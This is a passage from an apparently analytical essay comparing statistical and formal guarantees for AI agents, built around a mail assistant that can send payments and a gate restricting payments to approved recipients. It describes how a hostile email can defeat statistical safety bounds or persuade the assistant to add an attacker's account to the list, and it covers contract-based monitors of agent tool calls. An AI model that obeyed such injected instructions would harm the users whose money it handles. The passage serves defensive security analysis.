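The claims also differ in what it takes to refute them. A single payment to an unlisted recipient proves that an assumption behind the formal claim was false, and the company can start looking for the cause. The statistical claim allows up to 3 percent of attacks to succeed, so one fraudulent payment does not refute it. Seven successes in 100 trials would be strong evidence against it, because a system with a true rate of 3 percent would produce seven or more only about 3 percent of the time. But a company that discovers a fraudulent payment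 rarely knows how many failed attempts came before it.

### The case for a difference of degree

Both claims have the form "if these assumptions hold, this bound holds". Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe this common structure for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control, such as cars and robots. An abstract guarantee $\hat G$ is a property of a model $m$ and of the data $x$ that engineers used to build or test it. An operational guarantee $G$ is a property of the real system $w$ in its environment $e$. An assumption $A$ connects the two:

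$$(m,x)\models \hat G\ \text{ and }\ (w,e,m,x)\models A\quad\Rightarrow\quad (w,e)\models G .$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". For the gate, $m$ is the mathematical description of the code, and $A$ includes the accuracy of the list. For the 300 trials, $x$ is the test results, and $A$ includes the condition that the attacks in use resemble those in the test. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", an assumption that conformal prediction needs.

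They also surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Proofs also depended heavily on unstated conditions. Papers that guaranteed safety often omitted their assumptions about sensors, and few stated their assumptions about their neural networks. However, the survey excluded security research, so it contains little about assumptions that an opponent is trying to break.

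The no-free-lunch theorems, which limit what any method can learn from data alone, provide a deeper argument for a difference of degree. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain them with the example of someone who guesses on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how earlier breakfasts turned out. The three breakfasts have eight possible histories, and there are 128 methods of guessing. Every method makes no errors in one of the eight histories, one error in three of them, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average, including one that always bets against the pattern so far.

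David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this conclusion assumes every history is equally probable, which is a strange assumption because it makes the past useless as a guide to the future. Without that assumption, the theorems support only the weaker result that any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well.

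Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this leaves room for a justification relative to a model. Suppose a developer supplies past messages and a list of candidate filters, then keeps the filter that makes the fewest errors on those messages. If the messages are i.i.d., a variant of the PAC bound for a finite list applies. With 1,000 filters and 10,000 messages, the chosen filter's expected error is within 1.9 percentage points of the best one's. A developer who instead keeps the filter with the most errors will end up equally close to the worst one. The theory therefore gives a good reason to choose the filter with the fewest errors, but only relative to the list and the i.i.d. assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the assumption can be relaxed slightly, to data whose distribution stays stable over time, but not much further.

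The theory cannot justify the list or the assumption. A developer may believe that next month's mail will resemble last month's because it always has, but that inference depends on another assumption of the same kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this regress to David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Sterkenburg (2024) adds in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that a theorem justifies conclusions about a real problem only as far as that problem matches the formal one.

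The same reasoning applies to the gate. Its proof is certain, but an engineer believes that the processor will execute the code correctly tomorrow because processors of that type have done so before. On this view, both claims are conditional and their conditions rest on experience, but the experience behind the gate is much better. This fits with how Szyller describes the field. Szyller places guarantees on a spectrum from empirical through statistical to formal, and sets researchers the goal of moving machine learning towards the formal end.

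### Contracts that carry probabilities

Engineers can express both kinds of claim as an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it guarantees if those needs are met. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines such contracts for an agent's tool calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation limits, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within them. A guarantee can also require a later action, for instance that whenever the gate refuses a payment, someone eventually tells the user. A monitor follows the calls and distinguishes broken assumptions from broken guarantees, so the company can tell whether the fault lies with the agent or the service it relied on.

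Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, attach a probability to each contract. Their example is a robot in a care home. One layer checks its plan against the instructions and rules, another checks that the surroundings are ones in which it may act, and a third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption of the next. If the guarantees hold with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, then

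$$\Pr[\text{all three hold}]\ \ge\ \max(0,\;p_1+p_2+p_3-2),$$

even if failures in different layers are related. Three probabilities of 99 percent give at least 97 percent.

Bensalem and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no proof where possible, but argue that the guarantee for a whole agent has to be probabilistic because the language model and its environment are unpredictable. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) similarly finds probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems, but hard to combine with the verification methods that engineers use for ordinary software.

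The main obstacle is estimating the probabilities. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so its records are not i.i.d., and Bensalem and colleagues conclude that standard PAC theory does not directly apply. They list several partial substitutes, including Barber and colleagues' conformal method for non-exchangeable data, but nobody has yet extended these to layered agents. A company must also re-estimate every probability after updating the model.

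Bensalem and colleagues also propose contracts that weaken gradually. Any breach of the assumption cancels the guarantee in a classical contract, whereas in theirs a breach of size $\varepsilon$ would weaken it by an amount at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. The total variation bound already gives the statistical claim this property, since a shift of 2 points weakens the guarantee by at most 2 points. Extending the idea to an agent's plans would require a distance between the meanings of two plans, and Bensalem and colleagues know of no adequate definition.

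Their paper is mainly about safety rather than security, and the formula has a weakness when there is an attacker. Suppose $p_1$ is the 99 percent chance that the mail assistant resists an attack on a randomly drawn scenario. An attacker who uses only one of the 19 scenarios where the attack always works reduces $p_1$ to zero. The sum becomes $0+0.99+0.99-2$, which is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. A guarantee that weakens gradually doesn't help either, because the breach is as large as it can be.

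### The case for a difference in kind

The two claims give the input $x$ different roles:

$$\text{if } x\sim D \text{ and } A', \text{ then } \Pr[f \text{ fails on } x]\le\varepsilon ;$$

$$\text{if } A, \text{ then for every } x,\ \text{the gate does not fail on } x .$$

The statistical claim includes an assumption about where the input comes from. In the formal claim, the assumption $A$ concerns the list, the code and the routes to payment, and the conclusion covers every input. An attacker's basic move is to choose an input, which alone can make the statistical assumption false, whereas the formal conclusion already covers whichever input the attacker chooses.

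To make the formal claim fail, the attacker has to do something else, such as steal a password that allows changes to the list. The company can restrict who holds that password and check every change, but it cannot control what strangers write in their emails as long as its assistant reads them.

More trials with the same attack program lower the limit for that program but provide no limit for a better one. The difference is therefore not only one of degree, since more evidence of the same kind doesn't close the gap.

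This difference remains despite Sterkenburg and Grünwald's regress, which shows that nobody can justify either claim, or any other claim about the world, without relying on experience. Past reliability is good evidence about hardware, but it is poor evidence about an opponent who can study an engineer's expectations and benefits from violating them.

The strongest objection is that some proofs also have assumptions that an input can make false. If the assistant may edit the approved list, a message could persuade it to add the attacker's account. The theorem would remain true, but the gate would pay the attacker. A message could also persuade an employee to approve the account. A proof therefore puts a system in a different category only if the company also prevents whoever writes the inputs from making the proof's assumptions false.

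Developers can sometimes prove that too. *Agenra*'s gate uses rules that a tool's response cannot rewrite. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further with a programming language for agents and a proof, checked in Lean, of noninterference, which means that data the developer marks as untrusted cannot affect results marked as protected. The theorems cover the program that calls the language model, so the guarantee holds for every agent written in the language. For the mail assistant, a similar proof could show that no text from a stranger can change the approved list, though it could not protect the staff member from a persuasive email. The proof would replace one of the gate's assumptions with a theorem that has assumptions of its own.

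### Guarantees that fit neither description

Some guarantees involve probability and still hold against hostile inputs. Szyller's main example is differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. The publisher adds random noise so that, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S],$$

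where $M$ is the publishing procedure. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, including someone's data makes any result at most 11 percent more probable. This holds whatever an attacker knows or does with the output, because the only randomness in the claim comes from the publisher's own noise.

Randomized smoothing uses noise in the same way, so its guarantee covers any change an attacker makes to an image within the permitted distance. Guarantees for classifiers that can abstain hold for any inputs, if the training sample is sound and the true rule belongs to the chosen class. The guarantee for adaptive conformal inference holds for every sequence of inputs, and its proof uses no probability.

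These cases count against placing guarantees on a single scale with statistics in the middle and proof at the end. A smoothing certificate at 95 percent confidence holds against an attacker who stays within the certified distance, whereas a held-out limit at 99.99 percent confidence fails against one who goes outside the catalogue. The difference depends on whether the guarantee covers every input the attacker can choose or assumes something about how the attacker chooses, not on the confidence level.

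They are also a reason to divide guarantees by whether an attacker can invalidate them by choosing inputs, rather than by whether they are statistical or formal. An attacker can invalidate the guarantee from the 300 trials this way, but not those from the gate, smoothing or adaptive conformal inference, as long as their other assumptions hold. Some methods combine both kinds of guarantee. Robust conformal prediction covers every small change to an image, but its coverage rate still assumes that the attacker did not choose the original image.

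*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* proposes a method that separates these parts. It trains a model to give an answer and then prove to a checking program that the answer is correct. The model succeeds with high probability on inputs from a given distribution, which is an average-case claim. The checker's guarantee covers every input, so no model can get the checker to accept a wrong answer, except perhaps with a small probability. If an attacker chooses unusual inputs, the model may fail more often to produce valid proofs, but the user then sees a refusal instead of a wrong answer.

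A formal proof requires a definition of a correct answer that a program can check, such as "the recipient is on the list." The company can therefore prove where the assistant may send money, but it still has to test whether the assistant should have sent it, because a program can't check "the user would have wanted this payment."
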